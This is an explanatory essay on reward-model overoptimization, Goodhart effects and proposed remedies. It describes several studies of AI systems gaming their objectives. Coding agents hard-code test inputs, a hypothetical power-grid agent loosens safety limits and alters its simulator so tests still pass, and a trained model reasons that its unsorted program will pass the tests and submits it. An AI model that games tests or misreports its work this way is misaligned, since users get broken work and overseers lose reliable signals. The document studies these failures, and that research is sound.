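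A proxy score may also rise sharply without measurable harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had only started using the right vocabulary, and it was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

On this scale, even the catastrophic Goodhart that Kwa and colleagues describe counts only as a complete loss of the gains, because true utility returns to the base policy's level.

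### Where the gains would run out

The break-even point is the amount of optimization at which the gold score has fallen back to the base policy's level. It follows from the two fitted formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence.

For best-of-n, the gold score is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. The KL divergence is therefore four times as large at the second zero as at the peak.

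For reinforcement learning, the gold score is d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The score therefore reaches zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak's distance, or e² (about 7.4) times its KL divergence. At four times the peak's KL divergence, reinforcement learning would still keep 61% of its greatest gain, while best-of-n would have lost all of its gain.

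These ratios don't depend on α or β, so knowing where the gold score peaks is enough to calculate the break-even point. The table does this for best-of-n, with three hypothetical peaks:

| Gold score peaks at n = | KL at peak (nats) | KL at break-even (nats) | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 59,000 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 5.2 million |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 23.6 | 50 billion |

For large n, the break-even n is roughly the fourth power of the peak n, divided by 20. A proxy whose gold score peaked at n = 1,000 would therefore need about 50 billion samples per prompt to do net harm, over 800,000 times as many as in the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues. At the 60,000 samples used in that experiment, the proxy would still have 91% of its maximum gain. Only a proxy that peaked at around n = 32 or earlier would reach break-even within their data.

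The figure of 50 billion is an extrapolation far beyond the measured range. The best-of-n formula, extended from about 6 nats, correctly predicted results up to 10, but no data show that it still holds at 23.6. The gold score might level off before then, or drop much faster once the samples include a rare kind of answer that the proxy badly overrates. The calculation does show why a clear decline in the measured range can be far from net harm.

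### Why the formula predicts unlimited loss

Beyond the break-even point, both formulas keep falling forever. Gao and colleagues write that the β term "in the limit of optimization, results in an unbounded loss of utility", and compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can fall without limit. This unlimited loss comes from the shape of the curve the researchers chose, and no experiment observed it.

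If the proxy that peaks at n = 1,000 has a gold score of 1 there, or one standard deviation above the base policy's average, the formula gives a gold score of −8.7 at 100 nats, which would take about 10^44 samples, and −51 at 400 nats. But the actual average can't fall without limit. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, and no policy's average can be lower than the lowest gold score among them. As n grows, best-of-n also settles on the answer that the proxy scores highest, so the average gold score approaches that answer's gold score.

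The formula must fail even sooner than that, because losses have a limit. Aouad and colleagues proved that a policy can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations at K nats, and the same proof with the signs reversed shows that it can't lose more than that either if true scores follow a bell curve. This limit grows in proportion to d, whereas the loss in the best-of-n formula eventually grows with d². In the example, the predicted loss passes the limit at about 175 nats and is impossible from then on. Real gold scores only roughly follow a bell curve, so the actual crossing point would differ.

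The losses within the measured range are small compared with this limit. At 10 nats, no policy could score below −4.5, and deliberately choosing the worst of 60,000 answers each time would give an average of about −4.3. A policy that has lost only some of its gains scores far above both figures, because the proxy still ranks most answers roughly correctly.

### A theorem about catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy acknowledge that most published examples of systems exploiting a flawed reward are benign, and ask under what conditions the result would be catastrophic.

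In their model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and gives an agent a proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A policy is a whole course of action, such as everything a coding agent does while maintaining a company's software.

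The researchers compare the agent's performance with two reference values:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot making random movements would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected result from a highly capable agent that optimizes a reward unrelated to those preferences. If the reward came from a neural network with random parameters, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world until its cameras showed whatever pattern the network happened to score highest.

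They expect the primordial value to be far lower, since doing great damage takes skill. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the designer sets between the two values.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D(threshold, primordial value + half its standard deviation) / a

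Here D(p, q) is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If even that outcome is rarely attainable, a is tiny and the designer needs an enormous amount of information.

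### The toy case, step by step

The paper explains the theorem with a special case in which one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true reward of 0. In this case, only one outcome in a million is attainable, and a policy picked at random leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time.

1. Sort all the outcomes at random into a million groups, then draw one group at random. Only outcomes in that group are attainable.
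2. The designer has to write the proxy before knowing which group that will be.
3. The agent learns which group it is and brings about the outcome in it that the proxy scores highest. The designer therefore needs the proxy's favorite to be safe in most of the million groups.
4. If the proxy contains no information about safety, its favorite in each group is in effect a random outcome, with a 0.1% chance of being safe. This is the primordial value. Picking a policy at random gives 90%, the contemporary value.
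5. To raise the chance for one group from 0.1% to 50%, the proxy needs at least D(0.5, 0.001) bits, or about 4. Raising it to 90% takes 8.5 bits.
6. The groups are independent, so information about one doesn't help with another, and the costs add up. The designer needs at least 4 million bits to reach 50%, and 8.5 million to do as well as a random policy.

In this example, an agent with a poor proxy does much worse than random behavior because a random policy is usually safe, while a random outcome usually isn't. The theorem assumes this difference in value rather than proving that it exists in the world, and calculates how much information is needed to avoid the resulting loss.

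Aouad and colleagues say that their model shares this approach, but in it an answer that the data contain no information about is on average as good as the base policy's, so missing information alone can't cause net harm. In the catastrophe model, choosing an outcome that the proxy contains no information about is almost always a disaster. This difference explains much of the contrast between the mild and severe predictions.

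### How much information is too much?

The 8.5 million bits in the toy case are only about a megabyte, the size of a photograph. The researchers give much larger estimates for a realistic coding agent. An outcome is the agent's entire future stream of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Any particular stream is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of acceptable alternatives.

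The theorem alone does not support the estimate of terabytes. The formula depends on how many bits it takes to pick out any safe outcome, not on how many it takes to describe a particular outcome in full, which may be terabytes. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long the outcomes are. It would take a full terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2^(8 trillion). That is conceivable, because almost all possible data streams are gibberish, but it is a separate empirical claim.

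The theorem also treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, a more serious limitation that the researchers acknowledge. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about another blackout a minute later. Real preferences follow patterns, and a reward model is useful because it can apply what it learned from some answers to others.

A second theorem partly relaxes this assumption. It divides the outcomes into categories, where outcomes in the same category share a reward and the rewards of different categories are independent. The bound keeps its form, but a now refers to the most attainable category. The researchers argue that this barely helps if the outcomes in a category are all attainable under the same conditions, since the category is then no easier to attain than any one of its members.

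Their argument is less convincing for broad categories, such as "the power grid keeps running much as it does today". The exact logs would differ between environments, but a capable agent could almost always bring about some version of this outcome. If the category were attainable 90% of the time, the 4 million bits in the example would shrink to a bound of 4.4 bits.

The second theorem also makes the designer's task easier by assuming that the agent already knows where the categories begin and end. Hibbard's proposal depended on a category of smiles, but no one had specified whether it included tiny artificial faces. A broad category makes the task easy only if its boundary remains accurate when an agent searches for the highest-scoring thing inside it.

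### Limited optimization is still useful

A poor proxy can still be useful in this model. The researchers also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit will beat the contemporary value under some amount of optimization. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

The proof starts with an agent that picks at random among those policies, then shifts probability toward the ones with higher proxy scores, under a KL penalty. The proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small constant, plus independent noise. For very light optimization, the shift is proportional to the proxy score. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad policy as a good one, so its effect cancels out on average and a small improvement remains. The initial rate of improvement equals the constant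 times the variance of the policies' true rewards. If the constant is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, the true reward initially rises by 0.004 per unit of optimization.

This result covers only the beginning of the curve, and it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. Together with the main theorem, it describes a rise followed by a fall, much like the measured curves. The similar shape is weak evidence that the measured curves would end as the theorem predicts, because the best-of-n measurements stop at 10 nats, while the theorem concerns an agent that maximizes its proxy completely.

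### A scale for catastrophe

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a different pair of reference values. They now call the idea behind the primordial value problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. The March theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the claim that falling toward its lower reference value would be a catastrophe needs a separate argument in each environment.

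The new upper reference, baseline value, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Anything lower is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. The researchers therefore add orthogonal value, which is the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the expected reward of a sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

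V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

An agent is 0.5-catastrophic if it loses at least half of the difference between baseline value and orthogonal value. In one example, the possible states of the world are squares on a 48 by 48 grid. The designer loves one square, hates another and cares little about squares far from both. Humans have already brought the world close to the loved square and will bring it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the starting position and 3.7 from further human progress. Orthogonal value is 0 because a square chosen without regard to preferences is as likely to be near the hated square as the loved one. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

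The more intuitive example is Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. An AI agent arrives to help a human who has spent a long time building a city. In a world of a billion cells with 440 possible contents each, a program whose formula takes only 12 characters can describe a completely random arrangement. Such an arrangement would almost certainly contain neither a city nor any of the giant spider-shaped buildings that the designer dreads. Orthogonal value is therefore far below baseline value but well above the worst possible result, which would require a malicious agent. This fits the usual worry that misaligned AI would destroy what people value as a side effect.

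The definition averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. An agent with a 1% chance of wiping out the whole city, and no effect otherwise, is 0.01-catastrophic, and so is an agent that is certain to destroy 1% of the city's value. Most people would find the first agent far more alarming, so η alone doesn't fully describe the risk.

### One answer or a whole environment

This scale can't be applied directly to the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Their zero point is the base policy, which is itself an AI system, while baseline value assumes that nobody deploys the agent. A chatbot could score below its base policy and still be more helpful than no chatbot. The experiments also didn't measure what gold score a text unrelated to human preferences would get, so there is no lower reference value.

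The larger difference is whether a failure can affect what comes later. In the reward-model experiments, a policy writes an answer, the gold model scores it, and the next prompt starts afresh, so a terrible answer lowers the average but doesn't affect later answers. An agent in a lasting environment can change the conditions for everything that follows. In the grid example, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a loss of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 times a loss of 1 at the first step only. If each step counted for 99.9% as much as the one before, the lasting loss would be 1,000 times as large.

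*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* illustrates this with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, much as coding agents have already altered tests to improve their scores. Both measures improve while the risk of a major blackout grows. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but might notice it too late.

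The mild declines in the text experiments are weak evidence that a powerful agent would fail mildly. No answer in those experiments could cause a blackout, and the gold score wouldn't have recorded one. The base policies were also trained on human writing, and best-of-n chose only among answers they would plausibly give. An agent that can plan over months and change its surroundings has much worse options, and a small error in its proxy might lead it to one of them.

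A severe decline in a text experiment would not show that catastrophe is likely. A gold score of −4 means that the answers are very bad by the gold model's standard, but it can't be converted into a measure of physical harm, such as damage to a power grid. The theorem doesn't provide a conversion, because it assumes complete knowledge of the environment, full maximization and an objective that never changes after the designer sets it. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a fixed model, which may not pursue its training objective. The researchers leave open when such models are safe.

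## Do stronger optimizers or known remedies change the picture?

Edge instantiation predicts that the same goal leads to worse and stranger results as the agent pursuing it becomes more capable. It also predicts that simple patches fail, because the agent moves on to another unintended solution. A single overoptimization curve can't test either prediction.

### A larger policy with the same reward model

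In a small test of whether capability matters, Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner and so peak at a lower KL divergence. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

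This counts against the simplest version of the prediction, but a larger language model isn't necessarily a stronger optimizer. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n samples, so the amount of selection is the same whatever the policy's size. Under reinforcement learning, the larger policy stayed closer to its starting point over the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra size may only help a policy imitate the human-written examples more accurately.

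Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and cautioned that stronger systems might break the trend, perhaps abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had already found abrupt changes in reinforcement-learning agents trained on flawed rewards. They varied the size of the agent's model, how finely it could control its actions, the noise in its observations and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, behavior changed qualitatively once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

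Finer control gives an agent more options, while a larger language model in a best-of-n experiment gets no extra options. The 2022 agents are therefore closer to the situation Yudkowsky described, and their results fit his prediction better.

### Coding agents and their tests

Software tests now serve as the proxy for much of the work that AI agents do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might use both in one query. A program that met the written specification would pass both sets, so Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the difference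 between the two pass rates.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some. Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Instead of writing a compiler, one agent hard-coded the test inputs in a 2,900-line table.

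More searching didn't solve the problem, since typical gaps stayed above zero throughout and the worst ones often grew. Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies, including refining one program step by step and branching out from the best program so far. With the agent Claude Code, all three left gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Another agent, Codex, got its best hidden-test results with the branching method, but a third, OpenCode, had its largest gap with it.

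Part of the gap is probably incompetence. A model that builds each feature separately and can't make them work together will fail the hidden tests without gaming anything. Difficulty also matters in games, where *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as the games got harder. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had cheated tended to cheat again.

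Zhao and colleagues' finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is compatible with the 2022 results because test suites have a maximum score. A correct program passes every visible test, so no trick can score higher, and more capable agents find correct programs more often. In the smile example, by contrast, the extreme solution scores far higher than the intended one, and a more capable optimizer is more likely to reach it. The SpecBench result is therefore encouraging for one common kind of proxy, but it provides little evidence about goals without a maximum score.

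### Training for longer

A ceiling doesn't help much if training rewards a trick before the model has learned to solve the task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter coding model through reinforcement learning. The model's reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A complete suite supplied the gold score.

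The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The decline began before the model regularly cheated by openly exploiting loopholes, as more of its programs passed the proxy tests while only partly meeting the complete ones. Regular cheating began around step 164, and its rate later approached 65%.

Beigi and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning about a fixed set of cheating programs changed during training. At step 40, the reasoning justified 82% of them as correct solutions. At step 200, it justified only 14% and described 74% as wrong. In one example, the model wrote that its program didn't sort the list, that the tests would accept the program anyway, and that it would submit it.

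This is much closer to deliberate manipulation than anything in the 2022 experiments on reward models. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that exploitation escalates as models become more capable, from exaggerating surface features such as length, to fabricating reasoning, to exploiting the judge's biases, and finally to tampering with the tests. The evidence from coding agents suggests that a stronger model may cheat on fewer tasks, but do it more knowingly when it does.

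A sudden change can still be predictable. Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. A score based on these answers crossed its threshold about 40 steps before cheating became regular. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts the onset of reward hacking before training starts. Its forecasts carried over to models of other sizes and to changes in the learning rate, the number of samples and the order of the prompts. However, they rely on reference runs, so they may not anticipate a kind of hacking absent from those runs.

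### Is choosing among samples safer than training?

If reinforcement learning is a stronger optimizer than best-of-n, it might be safer for developers to only filter a model's outputs. Buck wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) that training on human feedback didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering, and a dispute followed in the comments.

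The commenter davidad argued that human raters reward answers for looking well reasoned. In ordinary text, looking well reasoned tends to go with being coherent and accurate. A filter selects from ordinary text, so it keeps much of that connection, whereas reinforcement learning can make answers look better reasoned without making them more coherent or accurate. In Garrabrant's terms, reinforcement learning adds a causal failure that filtering avoids.

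Sam Marks, who worked with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offered a toy model. An answer mixes the output of three modules: one that is both true and persuasive, one that is only true, and one that is only persuasive. Suppose the modules start with equal weights of one third, and their outputs follow bell curves with averages of 1, 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1. If raters measure only persuasiveness, the two methods give these averages:

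| | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0.67 |
| Filtering for answers with a persuasiveness of 2 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Training the weights for persuasiveness | 2 | 0 |

Filtering for persuasive answers improves truth because their persuasiveness often comes from the module that also contributes to truth. About one answer in 60 is persuasive enough to pass the filter. Training instead gives all the weight to the purely persuasive module, since it has the highest average persuasiveness.

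Paul Christiano objected that this trade-off is built into the model, because the three weights have to add up to one. Marks himself doubted that the example explained observed overoptimization, which also occurs under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues' data support that doubt, since the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores at equal proxy scores.

Buck replied to davidad that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally reweights the base policy's answers, much as a filter does. Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that this comparison fails when errors are very large. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly among a million ordinary sentences, which score between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence, which scores 100,000 by mistake. If developers keep only sentences that score above 99, the bad one comes up about once in 10,000 draws. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of 5,000 produces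 it 99.8% of the time. Doubling the penalty reduces this to about 2%, but a sentence scoring 100 is then only 1% more likely than one scoring 0, so the optimization achieves almost nothing.

Filtering is safer in this example only because it is weak. Best-of-60,000 would select the bad sentence about 6% of the time, and best-of-10-million almost always. Erik Jenner made the general point that strong enough filtering also runs into extremal Goodhart, and wrote that people may consider it safe because they never filter that hard. davidad answered that some answers are probably both as popular as possible and as useful as possible. Even if such answers exist, raters would score them the same as equally popular but useless ones, so the filter would not favor them. Jenner accepted that training was probably worse, but not that the difference would matter under heavy selection.

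### Limits on how far the policy can move

The simplest remedies leave the proxy unchanged and limit the optimization. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy score was higher with it, which widened the gap between the two. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

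Early stopping helps only if developers know roughly where to stop. Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the KL budget as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimization in a different way. It chooses at random from the best fraction q of the things the base policy might do. Suppose the base policy picks evenly among 1,000 plans. One of them would cause damage of 500 and the rest would cause none, but the proxy ranks the harmful plan first. The expected damage is then:

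- 0.5 for the base policy, which picks the harmful plan once in 1,000 times;
- 500 for a maximizer, which always picks it;
- 5 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks evenly among the top 100 plans.

In general, a quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, so its expected damage is at most 1/q times the base policy's, however badly the proxy errs. A KL limit doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can make a very rare answer millions of times as likely while its KL divergence stays small. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee to the quantilizer's, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

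A satisficer may take any acceptable plan, while a quantilizer specifies how to choose among them. But a quantilizer depends on the base policy being fairly safe. If the base policy causes a blackout once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause one in 100. It also has to choose a whole plan at once, because ten successive choices with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of steps 10 billion times as likely as under the base policy.

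Developers still have to choose q without knowing where the proxy fails. In the earlier example, where the proxy was wrong only about the 1% of answers it scored highest, q = 0.1 gives an average true score of 0.90, close to the best possible. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks only from the answers the proxy scores wrongly, and the average falls to 0.50, the same as with no selection.

### Retraining the reward model

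Another approach is to improve the proxy as the policy changes. Developers can pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how much this would help. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The k rounds together give

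gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. It leaves the gain from α unchanged, so by Gao and colleagues' interpretation it does nothing about regressional Goodhart. It also has diminishing returns, since going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

With the earlier made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives a peak gold score of 1.36 at d = 2.72. Two rounds over the same distance would give 2.30. The peak would rise to a gold score of 2.72 at twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. With k rounds, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. In this model, developers could keep delaying overoptimization by continuing to retrain the reward model.

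The prediction can't hold for many rounds. With seven rounds over the original distance of 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats), the formula gives a gold score of 4.0. Aouad and colleagues' limit on any policy's gain at that divergence is 3.84 if scores follow a bell curve. The error comes from the start of each round, where the formula's slope is far too steep. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula must fail below some minimum distance. They also assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test the prediction.

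New comparisons can correct a reward model only where the judges are right. If the judges prefer flattering answers, each retrained reward model will score those answers higher too.

### Several reward models at once

A reward model's mistakes depend partly on the random seeds used to train it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, changing only the seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test data varied by about a percentage point or less, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

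An ensemble uses this disagreement by scoring each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose five models score three answers, and the multiple is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
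|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by the mean puts the second answer above the first, but the two cautious methods reject it. None of the three methods rejects the answer that all the models overrate.

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small proxies. In some experiments, they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Neither cautious way of combining the proxies' scores led to overoptimization under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats). Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with the flipped labels. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced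 overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. Without these methods, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. On a summarization task with best-of-n, summaries chosen using ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, the more varied ensembles made overoptimization rarer but didn't eliminate it. A separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more overoptimization than a larger reward model trained on that data.

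The remaining errors were ones that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of the answers in one task's training data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after optimization against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

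The difference in results probably comes from the labels. Coste and colleagues' labels came from a gold model, and the errors they added were random, so those errors gave the proxies no consistent wrong preference to learn. Human comparisons contain consistent preferences, such as for somewhat longer summaries, and every model trained on them can take the same preference too far. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem that fits both findings. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy converges to the one the gold reward would give. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best by the biased score.

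Using larger reward models doesn't reliably remove such biases either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the models. They scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones. On one type of exploit, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

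### What happens after a patch

Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy concerns bans on particular tricks, which none of the limits and improvements above rely on. Beigi and colleagues tested something close to this idea. At step 180, when their model was cheating on about 40% of tasks, they copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward.

Three copies each had two of the three loopholes closed, leaving a different one open. Although nobody told the model that the reward had changed, cheating through the remaining loophole reached 61%, 54% or 49% within 60 steps, depending on the loophole, and made up 85% to 91% of all cheating. The model's ability to explain that loophole increased 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did.

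The researchers trained another copy on the complete test suite. Its cheating dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and its honest solutions recovered. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, regular cheating returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run. The correct reward had nearly stopped the cheating without removing what the model had learned about the tests.

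The redirected cheating is the clearest case of the predicted resistance to patches, but the researchers had deliberately left a loophole open, and the model had already been exploiting the reward. The result shows that a policy will move quickly to a known alternative, but not that there is always another loophole to find. The patch worked until the researchers removed it, so the return of cheating doesn't show that the patch failed.

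Beigi and colleagues also removed patterns of activity inside the model associated with judging correctness, predicting the tests' verdict and reasoning about exploits. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test suite barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures became more common, and the researchers don't regard the method as a clean remedy. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling a model to follow the rules also reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

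Most of these remedies don't fail the way edge instantiation predicts. KL penalties and quantilizers stop the policy before the decline without changing the flawed score. Retraining moves the peak further away. Under best-of-n, the cautious ensembles removed the decline up to 8.4 nats, the furthest Coste and colleagues measured, but that is too little to distinguish removal from a long delay. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles only reduced the decline unless the researchers added a small KL penalty. The errors that ensembles missed, such as too many lists, were already present with single reward models, so the ensembles hadn't created them. The best example of a remedy that led to a new extreme is still the reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained, which kept the gold score from falling while the policy learned to refuse requests.

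Yudkowsky's hypothesis also predicts that a patch which works on a weak agent will fail on a strong one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing this, using models that answer questions about images. It compared two reward designs across a range of model sizes. The better design reduced hacking and, contrary to the prediction, the rate fell further in larger models, though it was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters. As in the coding tests, a larger model can earn the reward by getting more answers right. A harder test of the prediction would need a goal for which some strange solution outscores every correct answer.
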